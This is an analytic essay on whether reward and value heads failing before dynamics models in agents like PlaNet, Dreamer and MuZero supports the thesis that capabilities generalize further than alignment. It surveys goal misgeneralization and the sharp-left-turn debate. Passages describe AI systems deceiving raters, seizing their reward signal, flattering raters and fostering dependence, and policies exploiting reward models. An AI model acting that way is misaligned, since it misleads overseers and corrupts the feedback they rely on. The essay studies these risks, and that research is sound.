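# When reward and value heads fail before the dynamics model: what this shows about how learned goals and world knowledge generalize

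## The parts of a model-based agent and the inference in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or robot controller, improves its behaviour by trial and error in an environment that returns numerical rewards. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and uses these predictions to choose its behaviour or to train it. Many such agents have separate learned parts, one to predict what will happen next, one to predict the immediate reward, and one to estimate the long-run reward that can be expected from a situation.

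These parts can fail separately. Under a distribution shift, when test conditions differ from training conditions, an agent may still predict correctly where its movements take it while its reward estimates go badly wrong. Some AI safety researchers hold that learned capabilities, especially world knowledge, generalize further than learned goals, and such cases seem relevant to this thesis. Whether a failed reward estimate supports it depends on what the parts are, what trains each of them, and when the agent uses them.

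### States, actions, reward and value

The usual formal description of the problem is the Markov decision process. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as five components: a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ that attaches a number to each move from one state to another, a transition kernel $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ of at least 0 and below 1. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

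$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, $r_2$ is the reward for the one after it, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the futures that can follow from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for the third action from now adds 0.81 to the present value. Value sums these immediate rewards over a whole future, so it depends on the reward function, the transitions and the policy that picks the actions. A change in any one of them can change the value of a state even if the other two stay the same.

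In practice the agent seldom sees the full state. A single video frame, for example, does not show how fast a ball is moving. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the underlying state from the observation, which may be partial, and defines a policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to the next action. Zhu also distinguishes model-based agents from model-free ones, which learn a policy or a value function directly from experience and have no explicit predictive model of the environment.

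### The parts and what trains them

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces DreamerV3, an agent that has every part relevant here. A "head" is a small network that takes the agent's internal representation as input and outputs one quantity.

| Part | Output | Training target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | a compact internal state, from the current image and the history | the image, the reward and the end-of-episode signal, all of which the state must allow other networks to recover; also the dynamics model's prediction | prediction loss, plus a divergence term with weight 0.1 |
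| Dynamics model | the next internal state, from past states and actions | the state that the encoder computes once the next image has arrived | divergence between the two distributions, weight 1 |
| Reward head | the immediate reward | the reward that the environment actually paid | negative log-likelihood |
| Value head (critic) | the distribution of discounted future reward under the current policy | a return estimated mostly along imagined trajectories | negative log-likelihood |
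| Policy (actor) | a probability for each action | actions whose estimated return exceeds the value head's estimate | policy gradient, plus a bonus for varied actions |

The dynamics model receives a target with many components at every time step, because every new image yields a new internal state to predict. The reward head receives one number per step, and in many environments that number is nearly always zero. The value head has no direct observation to learn from at all. Its target in imagination is the so-called λ-return $G_t$,

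$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[\lambda\, G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\, v_t\right]$$

where $c_t$ marks whether the episode continues and $\lambda$ sets how far the estimate relies on later rewards as opposed to the value head's own guess. The rewards $r_t$ come from the reward head, the states along which the sum runs come from the dynamics model, and $v_t$ comes from the value head itself. A wrong value can therefore originate in any of the three. DreamerV3 softens this a little by also fitting the value head to real rewards from stored experience, at weight 0.3.

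Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use "world model" to mean the transition function together with the reward predictor, as *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes. A claim that an agent's world model generalized well may therefore cover the reward head too. To judge the dynamics model alone, readers need a separate figure for the predicted states.

### When three designs use their reward and value heads

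PlaNet, introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), is the simplest case. It has an encoder, a transition model and a reward head, but no policy or value network. A decoder reconstructs the image to provide a training signal but is not used in planning. At every time step, the planner samples a batch of candidate action sequences, runs each through the transition model, adds up the rewards that the reward head predicts, keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new candidates around them, and repeats. It then executes only the first action and plans again from the next observation. The reward head scores thousands of imagined futures before each move, so if a distribution shift makes it give high scores to the wrong outcome, the agent's behaviour changes immediately.

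PlaNet adds up rewards only as far as its planning horizon. Its successor Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), adds a value head to estimate rewards beyond the horizon, and uses the reward and value heads in training instead of when acting. The agent fits its dynamics model and reward head to stored experience. It then imagines trajectories that start from states in that experience, predicts rewards and values along them, and adjusts the policy to raise the resulting estimates while the dynamics stay fixed. To act in the environment, it computes the current state with the encoder and picks an action with the policy. DreamerV3 also works this way, and acts "without lookahead planning".

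This scheme depends heavily on the value head. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps ahead and uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a reward loses half its weight only after about 230 steps. If rewards arrive at a steady rate, less than 5 per cent of the discounted total falls within those 16 steps, and the value head has to estimate the rest.

A trained Dreamer agent does not use its reward head to choose actions, so under a shift it can act well with a badly wrong reward head or act badly with an accurate one. Errors in the reward and value heads affect behaviour only through training, either the training that has already shaped the policy or further training under the new conditions.

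MuZero, from Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, plans at every move, as PlaNet does. It uses a tree search that reads the reward, value and policy estimates at each imagined position, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Its dynamics model, however, learns in a different way. One function turns past observations into a hidden state, another takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state, and a last one reads policy and value off the hidden state. A single loss trains all of them together:

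$$L = \sum_{k}\left[L_{\text{reward}}(k) + L_{\text{value}}(k) + L_{\text{policy}}(k)\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$k$ is the number of imagined steps ahead, up to five in the published experiments, and $\theta$ is the network parameters. The first three terms compare predicted reward with observed reward, predicted value with a return computed from real play and search, and predicted policy with the policy that the search recommends. The last term keeps the parameters small. No term compares a predicted state with what actually happened next, and Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with the Dreamer line, whose likelihood losses favor matching the observed data whether or not the matched detail affects the value.

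Grimm and colleagues give the theory behind MuZero's approach. Two models are value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. A Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose an action leads to room A, but a learned model wrongly predicts room B. If the value function assigns 5 to both rooms, there is no immediate reward, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the update is 4.5 either way, so the wrong model is value equivalent to the true one for this value function. If a second value function assigns 5 to room A but 1 to room B, the wrong model gives 0.9 instead of 4.5, and the two models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of value-equivalent models shrinks as more policies and functions are added, until only the true model remains. *Proper Value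 Equivalence* (2021) notes that, short of that limit, these models may ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

MuZero's dynamics are therefore not separate from its objective. To report that its dynamics model survived a shift while its value head failed, an experimenter would need a measure of dynamics accuracy other than the quantities in the loss, such as a decoder trained afterwards on the hidden states. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the learned model generalizes poorly when used to evaluate policies unlike those seen in training, and that the policy prior in the search reduces this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

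### A current system: Dreamer 4

Recent agents separate the training of the parts further. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, without letting the agent interact with the game during learning. In the first phase, a large transformer learns to predict video given the players' actions, without using rewards. In the second phase, the researchers add a policy head that learns to predict the players' actions and a reward head that learns to predict the rewards for 20 tasks. These rewards are zeros and ones derived from event records in the dataset. In the third phase, the researchers freeze the transformer and train the policy and a new value head on imagined play.

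Two details of this design matter for comparing knowledge with goals. The heads read the transformer's representation through extra inputs that the rest of the network cannot read, so the current task cannot affect the model's predictions of events. In the second phase, half of the training sequences are clips in which a player accomplishes one of the tasks, and the dynamics loss excludes these clips so that the model does not learn to predict success too readily. The dynamics model and reward head therefore share a network but learn from different mixtures of data.

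The resulting agent obtains an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. When it plays, the policy head alone picks the actions, as in earlier Dreamers. That head was first trained to imitate human players, and a penalty in the third phase keeps it close to that starting point. Any goal one ascribes to the agent therefore comes partly from the demonstrations, not just from the reward head.

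Hafner and colleagues also tested how far the dynamics generalize. They trained the model on video with action labels from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and unlabelled video from two very different regions, the Nether and the End. By two measures of image similarity, its action-conditioned predictions in those two regions achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the gain from training with all labels. A model that had seen no video of the Nether made poor predictions there, so the extrapolation depended on having seen video of the regions.

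### The inference, step by step

Someone who takes the failure of a reward or value head as support for the thesis makes roughly the following argument. Each step needs a separate check.

1. An agent meets a distribution shift, and its reward head or value head goes wrong while its dynamics model is still accurate. The check is one of measurement: which part failed first, when the error of one is a difference between two numbers and the error of the other a distance between two predicted states.
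2. The dynamics model holds the agent's knowledge of the world, and the reward head holds its goal. Here one has to ask whether a reward head is a goal at all, or one more prediction about the environment whose subject happens to be reward.
3. An error of the value head is an error about the goal. Because values depend on transitions and on the policy as well as on reward, the check is to separate the error of knowledge from the error of objective.
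4. The gap between the parts reflects the difference between knowledge and goals, and has no other source. This requires a look at the data, since a part that saw fewer informative examples would be expected to generalize worse whatever its subject. A test that is to tell the thesis from its rivals has to hold this factor constant.
5. Therefore the goal of this agent generalized less far than its knowledge.
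6. The same holds for learned systems at large, including language models. The check is whether those systems contain anything that corresponds to the two parts.

Only step 1 reports an observation. A result can fully satisfy step 1 without supporting the thesis, for example if the reward head saw only one rewarded event for every ten thousand ordinary transitions. The case for treating the reward head as a goal is strongest for PlaNet, because its planner pursues whatever that head scores highly. In Dreamer, the policy chooses the actions, so step 2 needs a further argument that the reward head still represents what the policy pursues. For MuZero, even step 1 is hard to state.

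### Where the mapping appears in print

Researchers have linked capability to dynamics and goals to reward in published work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study agents that stay competent under a distribution shift but pursue something other than the intended goal, such as a game character that runs to the end of the level and ignores the coin it was supposed to collect. They write that reinforcement learning makes it possible to distinguish capabilities and goals formally, and that the two "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function.

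The remark is brief, and the experiments do not test it. The agents are model-free actor-critic networks, with no dynamics model or reward head whose errors could be compared. The paper's formal definition does not use the correspondence either. It depends on whether the agent's behaviour looks more like a reward-seeking agent's than an arbitrary, unoptimized policy's, and on whether the agent earns low reward. The remark's wording also creates a problem for step 2. If having a goal amounts to *understanding* the reward function, a mistake about reward is itself a failure of understanding, which makes it harder to separate knowledge from goals.

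Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy closer to the agents at issue, one that plans with a learned transition model and scores the planned trajectories with a learned reward model. A better transition model would ordinarily make the agent more competent under a distribution shift. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. In PlaNet, for example, the planner reliably reaches the state that the reward head overrates when the dynamics model is good, but often fails to reach it when the dynamics model is poor.

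The argument shows what follows if the reward model is biased, but it gives no reason to expect reward models to generalize worse than transition models. Ngo and colleagues are also cautious about equating the reward model's contents with goals. On their definition, the contents of PlaNet's reward model would count as goals if the model has learned "robust representations of desirable environmental outcomes", and they add that it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. They treat model-based policies mainly as a source of intuitions, since the systems they have in mind are large pretrained networks fine-tuned with model-free reinforcement learning. The argument needs amending for Dreamer-type agents, because a biased reward head distorts the policy during training in imagination, where a more accurate dynamics model would fit the policy more closely to the biased score.

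## The thesis that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Ngo and colleagues start from a reward model that is already biased, so expecting reward models to generalize worse than transition models requires a separate reason. The reason usually offered is the thesis that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Here, "capabilities" are the knowledge and skills that let a system get results, and "alignment" means that the system pursues what its designers want.

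Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the best-known statement of the thesis. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect such AI to be lethal, he writes: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), his colleague Nate Soares expects some AI to begin mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He expects its alignment, which had looked sound in testing, to fail at the same stage, and he calls this a "sharp left turn".

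Both men limit the claim to systems whose abilities already reach far beyond their training. An agent that has learned one video game and is tested on a rearranged level is not such a system. Their arguments also concern whole systems rather than components such as dynamics models and reward heads, so anyone applying the thesis to the parts of an agent has to check whether each argument still holds.

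Most of the debate has taken place in essays and online posts. Steven Byrnes (2025) reviews it in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, contrasting the views of Yudkowsky and Soares with those of Quintin Pope (2023) and Beren Millidge (2024). He also points to Ramana Kumar's 2022 list of nine arguments for the thesis and seven against.

### Why knowledge might carry further than goals

Yudkowsky's main argument is that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. If a system holds a false belief about its environment, one of its predictions will eventually fail, and training will adjust the system to remove the error. In his phrase, "reality hits back". A wrong goal produces no such failure as long as it agrees with the intended goal on the training cases.

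Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for every box it puts on the correct shelf, and the correct shelf is blue in every training run. A robot that aims for the correct shelf and one that aims for blue shelves earn the same points, so the reward does not favor either. They behave differently only in a warehouse where the correct shelf is green. By contrast, a robot that models boxes as weightless makes a wrong prediction the first time it lifts one.

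In Kumar's version of the argument, reality corrects bad ways of forming beliefs more consistently than any training process corrects a wrong goal. The pressure towards sound capabilities is therefore stronger, and powerful, general capabilities appear first.

The argument loses much of its force for the parts of a model-based agent. Let $D$ be the set of states and actions that occur in training, $p$ the true transition rule and $r$ the true reward function. A dynamics model $\hat{p}$ and a reward head $\hat{r}$ have nothing left to correct once

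$$\hat{p}(s'|s,a) = p(s'|s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) \quad\text{for all } (s,a) \text{ in } D$$

Within $D$, the observed reward corrects the reward head just as the next observation corrects the dynamics model, but the data doesn't determine what either should predict outside $D$. A robot trained only on dry floors can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about wet ones, just as it can be wrong about green shelves. If the dynamics model still does better outside $D$, the cause must be how the two learned functions extend beyond their data.

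Yudkowsky argues that a relatively simple core structure explains why general reasoning works across so many environments, and that alignment has no comparable core. Kumar lists two versions of this argument. In one, the "laws of intelligence" have a shorter description than any specification of doing what the person in charge means. In the other, the laws that govern the world are simple, for purposes of prediction and control, compared with what humans value. A learning process that favours simple solutions would then tend to learn the world's true regularities, which hold everywhere, but only an approximation of the alignment target.

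Soares describes the same asymmetry in terms of an "attractor well" for capabilities. Systems learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different training tasks, so they end up with similar abilities even when they start in different places. The goals those abilities serve can still vary, and nothing of similar strength pulls them towards the designers' preferences.

These claims are about human values, which are complicated, but the rewards in most experiments with model-based agents are simple. A platform game may give one point for touching a coin, while its dynamics include gravity, collisions and the movements of enemies. If simple functions generalize further, the reward head in this game should fail later than the dynamics model. When it fails first, the complexity of the target cannot be the reason. The cause could be scarce reward data, or a second, equally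 simple rule that fits the same data. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, "reach the right-hand end" fits as well as "touch the coin". The second explanation is close to Soares's free parameter, the part of the thesis that applies best to a reward head.

### Evolution and self-correction

Yudkowsky and Soares both rely on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on copies of one's genes, including through relatives. It produced brains that could eventually plan a Moon landing, although it never selected anyone for rocket engineering. But it did not produce people who want to maximize their fitness. People eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and once they understood reproduction they invented contraception. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs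 more accurate, but not to replace their appetites with calculations of genetic fitness.

A 2026 post written at the AI company Goodfire generalizes this last observation into a mechanism by which slightly flawed capabilities tend to correct themselves, while slightly flawed goals do not. For example, a model might pick up from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When the rule gives a wrong answer, that answer contradicts other results, or a program that depends on it poorly simulates a bridge in a storm. The model looks for the error, finds it, and learns to distrust its first guess, without the trainers having to do anything.

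Now suppose a model is trained to value niceness, but flattering the human raters sometimes scores better. The model ends up valuing things that seem nice and also likes to make people depend on it. It may notice this second desire, but it can judge the desire only by what it currently wants, and there is no failed calculation to show that the desire is a mistake. The post draws the same contrast in people. A student whose adrenaline surges in a mathematics exam tries to calm down because the surge makes passing harder, but people who use contraception feel no need to bring their desires back into line with natural selection.

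The post adds that almost any training improves general ability. If engineers meant to train a model on weather data but loaded Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would still become more knowledgeable. Alignment with human values, however, can be learned only from supervision that refers to those values. This resembles the difference in training signal between the dynamics model and the reward head in an agent with separate parts.

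The mechanism requires a system that pursues aims, notices when it falls short and can revise its own reasoning. A trained Dreamer agent cannot correct mistakes this way during a test, because its fixed policy alone picks the actions. Errors in the policy remain, whether they came from bad dynamics or bad rewards.

### Preference data and the pointer

Kumar's list includes a direct reply to the argument from feedback. Developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts, and the loss on preference data also corrects the model, perhaps as strongly as the loss on facts does. Developers already put great effort into data that describes safe behaviour, and better models could help them produce more and better data.

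Yudkowsky had already given reasons to reject this. Human ratings do not reliably measure whether an action was good, because an agent can also get a high rating by deceiving the raters or taking over the source of the signal. Raters also make systematic errors, and a model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly learns those errors too. On this view, preference data does correct the model, but some of the corrections are wrong.

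An experimenter who measures a reward head's errors against the environment's reward function is treating that function as the intended goal. This is reasonable in a game. But Yudkowsky's worry would remain even if the reward head predicted every reward correctly under every shift. The system could still be misaligned, because the rewards themselves may be a poor stand-in for what the designers want.

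Kumar also counters that alignment needs only a "pointer". Capability requires a great deal of knowledge, but once a model has that knowledge, directing it at a goal may only mean picking out something the model already represents. He notes that training GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarize cost thousands. The training used billions of words or word fragments, and the fine-tuning used only thousands of human judgements.

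Kumar notes that this contradicts the claim that the world is simpler than the target. The disagreement is about whether the target has to be learned from scratch or is already part of a good model of the world. If it is part of that model, the complexity of human values is no obstacle, since the model learns that complexity when it learns about people.

The pointer argument does not solve the problem of the two shelves. A robot with a good model of warehouses represents both "the correct shelf" and "the blue shelf", and its rewards fit both. The argument shows that selecting *a* concept takes little data, but not that the data selects the intended one. A test under the original conditions cannot show which concept the data selected.

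Kumar also raises the possibility that the capable systems people can actually build are not structured like ideal planners and have no obvious division into goals and capabilities. In that case, an agent with a separate reward head would be a poor model of them, whichever of its parts failed first.

### Millidge: judging is easier than achieving

Millidge argues the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict human ratings, and a language model, called the policy, is then trained to score well on it. Millidge started from a paper's conjecture that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy, and he gives five reasons to expect this.

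1. Reward models are small and easy to train. Often the reward model is a few layers, or a single linear layer, on top of the large network that holds the capabilities, and it works well without much training effort.
2. Uncertainty is easier to handle when judging. A system that is unsure how good something is can assume that it is bad. A system that is unsure how to reach a result has to explore, and has to guard against exactly the right dangers.
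3. Checking is easier than producing. Many results in the theory of computation have this form, for example that verifying a proof takes less work than finding one.
4. Human problems rarely come from misjudging outcomes. People fail because they do not know what they want or cannot bring it about, and seldom because they mistake a bad situation for a good one.
5. Children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can reliably get it.

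Only the first reason is about a component that resembles a reward head, and it is the most useful here. The reward heads in Dreamer agents are small too. A small size and a short training time are evidence that a head learns with little computation, but it may do so by relying on a feature that happens to track the reward in training. Such a head would break under a shift that separates the two. Millidge also acknowledges that a policy optimized directly against a reward model can find weaknesses in it, especially when the policy's network is much more powerful.

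The advice to assume the worst works only if the reward model detects that a situation is unfamiliar. If the reward head confidently gives an unfamiliar state a high score, nothing prompts caution. The evidence from adults and children has another limit, since it compares people's judgements with their own standards. A child who wants sweets is right, by the child's standards, that sweets are good. The thesis is about whether a system's standards match somebody else's, which this evidence doesn't test.

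Millidge uses "capabilities" to mean abilities to bring about outcomes. In a model-based agent, his comparison is therefore between the reward head, which judges outcomes, and the policy or planner, which pursues them. The inference from component failures compares the reward head with the dynamics model. Millidge could be right that a reward head generalizes further than a policy even if the dynamics model generalizes further than both. But he also expects a general model of the world to include an understanding of human values almost automatically, because people discuss their values so much. He therefore predicts no large gap between knowledge of the world and knowledge of what is good. A finding that reward heads lag far behind dynamics models across many agents would count against him more than a single failed policy would.

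### Pope on the evolution analogy

Pope rejects the historical case that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. He argues that human abilities took off because evolution had been very wasteful. A brain learns throughout life, but before culture existed, death erased everything it had learned. At a conservative two updates per second over a 20-year generation, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture accumulated information about 100,000 times as fast as genes did. AI developers do not train for billions of steps and then delete the result before each small adjustment, so Pope sees no comparable waste whose removal would make an AI's abilities take off.

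His second point, which bears more directly on distribution shift, is that each person learns from birth, from rewards and prediction errors, in the environment where that person lives. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two training runs of the same design on different data, rather than one system that trained in the ancestral environment and then met the modern one, as people tend to describe them.

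If Pope is right, the evolutionary case is not a precedent for a frozen agent whose reward head fails in a new level. The right comparison would be two agents with the same code and reward function, one trained in the old level and one in the new. His objection doesn't affect the argument about underdetermined goals, since the shelves example doesn't depend on evolution. But it does remove the case that made the general claim look as if it had already been observed.

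Pope also expects alignment techniques to mostly survive advances in capability. He lists eight techniques and eleven advances and predicts that no pairing of the two will interfere catastrophically, though he excludes methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He urges researchers to measure the interference but gives no measurements.

### Byrnes's attempt to reconcile the two sides

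Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about evolution as an analogy for AI training, but thinks a better analogy still supports some of the worry. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to be genetically fit. Ev gave them a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury, and tested the design in Africa at that time. The design worked, although none of these humans wanted fitness itself. Ev then left them alone, and when she returned, they had invented ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception.

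In this story, humans cause the distribution shift themselves. They generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without limit, and each round gives them options that Ev never considered. Their abilities keep up because they can test in the world whether a plan works. They have no such test of whether a result is good, so their behaviour drifts away from Ev's aim. Byrnes takes this to be the sense in which capabilities generalize further than alignment.

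Ev's drives also differ from a reward head, which is a learned predictor that can be wrong about the reward. The drive for sweet food is part of the reward function itself, and it responds to ice cream just as Ev built it to respond to sweetness. Nothing in the human brain has mispredicted a reward, so an experimenter who compared component errors would find no failure.

Byrnes also agrees with the other side in one sense. People can have firm preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. For example, he does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. If training can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can guide it well beyond its present abilities, and it can ask when in doubt.

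Byrnes thinks the two sides assume different amounts of supervision. Optimists picture an AI with a sound motivation and a human who can clarify what they want whenever something new comes up. Pessimists ask whether the motivation would stay sound while the AI repeatedly discovers new options on its own. Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers eventually to build systems that keep making such discoveries without people. He wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not yet do this to any significant degree, since they could accumulate corrections only during training or within a single context window, the limited text a model can work with at one time.

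Byrnes's account explains why the two camps can look at the same system and disagree, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which now depends on how robust a learned motivation is when the AI itself changes its situation. He gives reasons for concern about this but no measurements, and he leaves the outcome open.

### What "generalize further" can mean

The participants use the same phrase for at least three different claims, and an experiment that supports one may leave the others untouched.

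| Meaning | What it compares | Where it appears | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable off-distribution | how much each part's error grows when conditions change and learning has stopped | the argument that a goal can fit every training case and fail elsewhere | errors of a frozen agent under old and new conditions |
| Learned from less data | how many examples each part needs to reach a given accuracy | Kumar's pointer; Millidge's small reward models | errors after several different amounts of training |
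| Self-correcting after deployment | whether errors shrink without help from trainers | the Goodfire post; Byrnes on accumulating ideas | errors over time in an agent that goes on learning or reasoning |

A part can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A reward head may need only a few hundred rewarded examples to learn, yet fail when the shelves change colour. A dynamics model may need millions of transitions and fail badly in a new environment, then recover within an hour because every step provides the actual outcome to train on.

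Researchers who compare component errors usually stop the agent's learning, change the conditions, and measure how wrong each component is. This tests reliability off-distribution, but not data efficiency or self-correction. Data efficiency depends on the whole learning curve, and this method gives only one point on each component's curve. The curves might cross if both components saw ten times as much data. The method can't test self-correction because the agent is no longer learning.

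The self-correction claim has a counterpart in these agents, but it appears only if they keep learning after deployment. Each new observation then corrects the dynamics model, while the reward head is corrected only if someone keeps supplying the right reward. Suppose two identical agents enter a new level and only one still receives rewards. That agent might repair its reward head after a few coins. The other would improve its dynamics model but keep its faulty reward head, much as the Goodfire post would lead one to expect. If both agents were frozen, a test would find identical errors.

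Kumar observes that facts about the world are plentiful and easy to get, while information about a specific alignment target, such as what people prefer, is scarcer and harder to get. If the thesis includes this difference in data, a reward head that fails because it saw few rewards illustrates it, but if the thesis is that goals generalize worse even with equal data, the same failure is little evidence either way. Advocates seldom specify which version they mean. The second, stronger version would distinguish goals from rare facts of any kind, and an experimenter has to isolate it.

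Even a clean result on off-distribution reliability would be limited evidence for the thesis. Kumar counts demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, as only weak empirical support for it. These demonstrations show that the failure can happen, but the thesis is about what tends to happen, and to what extent, in much more capable systems. A component failure shows in more detail where an agent went wrong, but it is still a demonstration in a small system.

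Soares also expects that people have already seen most of the advance evidence about the problem. He does not regard a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, because he expects systems to do increasingly well on such measures before the sharp left turn. But then bad behaviour in present systems cannot count much in favour of his view either. Someone who holds the thesis in Soares's form should therefore change their mind very little when a reward head fails before a dynamics model. The result is more relevant to the plainer claim that learned reward predictors are less reliable than learned dynamics under a shift, provided that the two errors can be compared at all.

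## Establishing which part failed first

The errors of a dynamics model and a reward head are hard to compare because they have different units. A dynamics model's error may be measured in pixels, in distance between internal states, or in probability placed on the wrong next state, while a reward head's error is measured in points. The claim that the reward head failed first therefore has no meaning until the experimenter chooses a common unit, an error threshold for failure, and the kind of distribution shift.

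Even two dynamics errors may not be comparable. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports one-step errors for the same baseline design on several simulated control tasks, including 0.372 for pushing a block and 0.046 for moving a jointed arm. The first figure is a squared distance in the network's internal space and the second is an angle in radians, so the eightfold difference doesn't show that the arm model was more accurate. Each trained network also sets the scale of its own internal space. If one network's internal coordinates are all twice as large as another's, its squared error is four times as large even when the two predict equally well.

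### Three candidate units

The experimenter divides a part's error after the shift by its in-distribution error, measured on fresh data from the training conditions, to get a unitless ratio. If the dynamics error rises from 0.02 to 0.06 and the reward error from 0.1 to 0.2, the ratios are 3 and 2.

Because the ratio divides by training error, a part that was extremely accurate in training can look fragile after a tiny absolute increase in error. The ratio can also hide a useless part. If a reward of 1 arrives once in a thousand steps, a head that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.001. If rewards are equally rare after the shift, its ratio is 1, and it appears to have generalized perfectly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar point about the gap between training and test return, which is likely to be zero for an agent that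 acts at random.

A comparison with a trivial predictor solves this problem. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) includes a "zero model" that predicts a vector of zeros at every step. Another natural baseline for a dynamics model is to predict that the state doesn't change, and for a reward head it is to predict the average reward. A part that does no better than its baseline has failed, even if its error looks small. The same study scales errors in each state variable to a range from 0 to 1, which makes errors in positions and velocities comparable but gives an irrelevant variable as much weight as one the task depends on.

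Rank correlation with the truth measures whether a part puts cases in the right order. It suits a planner such as PlaNet, which only has to pick the best candidate plan. A reward head that halves every reward has a large error in points but a perfect rank correlation, and the planner would choose the same actions as with the true rewards.

Next states have no natural order, so the experimenter has to rank something derived from them. One option is to score the same plans under the learned and the true dynamics, using the true reward both times, and correlate the two rankings. Rank correlation can still miss the error that matters most, because a head may rank 999 of 1,000 plans correctly but put a terrible one at the top, and the planner will execute that one.

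The experimenter can measure the return lost because of each part's error by replacing that part with the true function and recording how much reward the agent collects. The results for both parts are in points, and they reflect only the errors that affect behaviour.

Prediction error is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) started with a dynamics model that a planner used to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model gave to real transitions. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often it does. But a survey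 by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

Replacing one part at a time is not enough, because the errors interact. Suppose a planning agent earns these returns after a shift (the numbers are invented):

| | True dynamics | Learned dynamics |
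|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 100 | 90 |
| **Learned reward** | 40 | 55 |

A report needs to give the effect of each error measured from both the fully correct agent and the agent as built. Adding only the reward head's error to the fully correct agent lowers its total by 60 points, and adding only the dynamics model's error lowers it by 10. The agent as built earns 55 points. Correcting its reward head raises that by 35, but correcting its dynamics model lowers it by 15 because the planner then reaches the overrated outcome more reliably, which is the effect that Ngo and colleagues describe.

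Published experiments often fill only part of the table. The MuZero study by He compared tree search in the learned model with the same search in the true one, using random play inside the model in place of the value network's estimates. Without guidance from the learned policy, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. But MuZero's learned model predicts rewards as well as hidden states, so the comparison replaced both at once and doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from each. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave their planners the true reward function, so their results fill only the upper row.

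In a frozen Dreamer agent, the policy alone picks the actions, so replacing either part has no effect on them. The experimenter would have to retrain the policy in imagination with each combination of parts.

### Thresholds and the meaning of "first"

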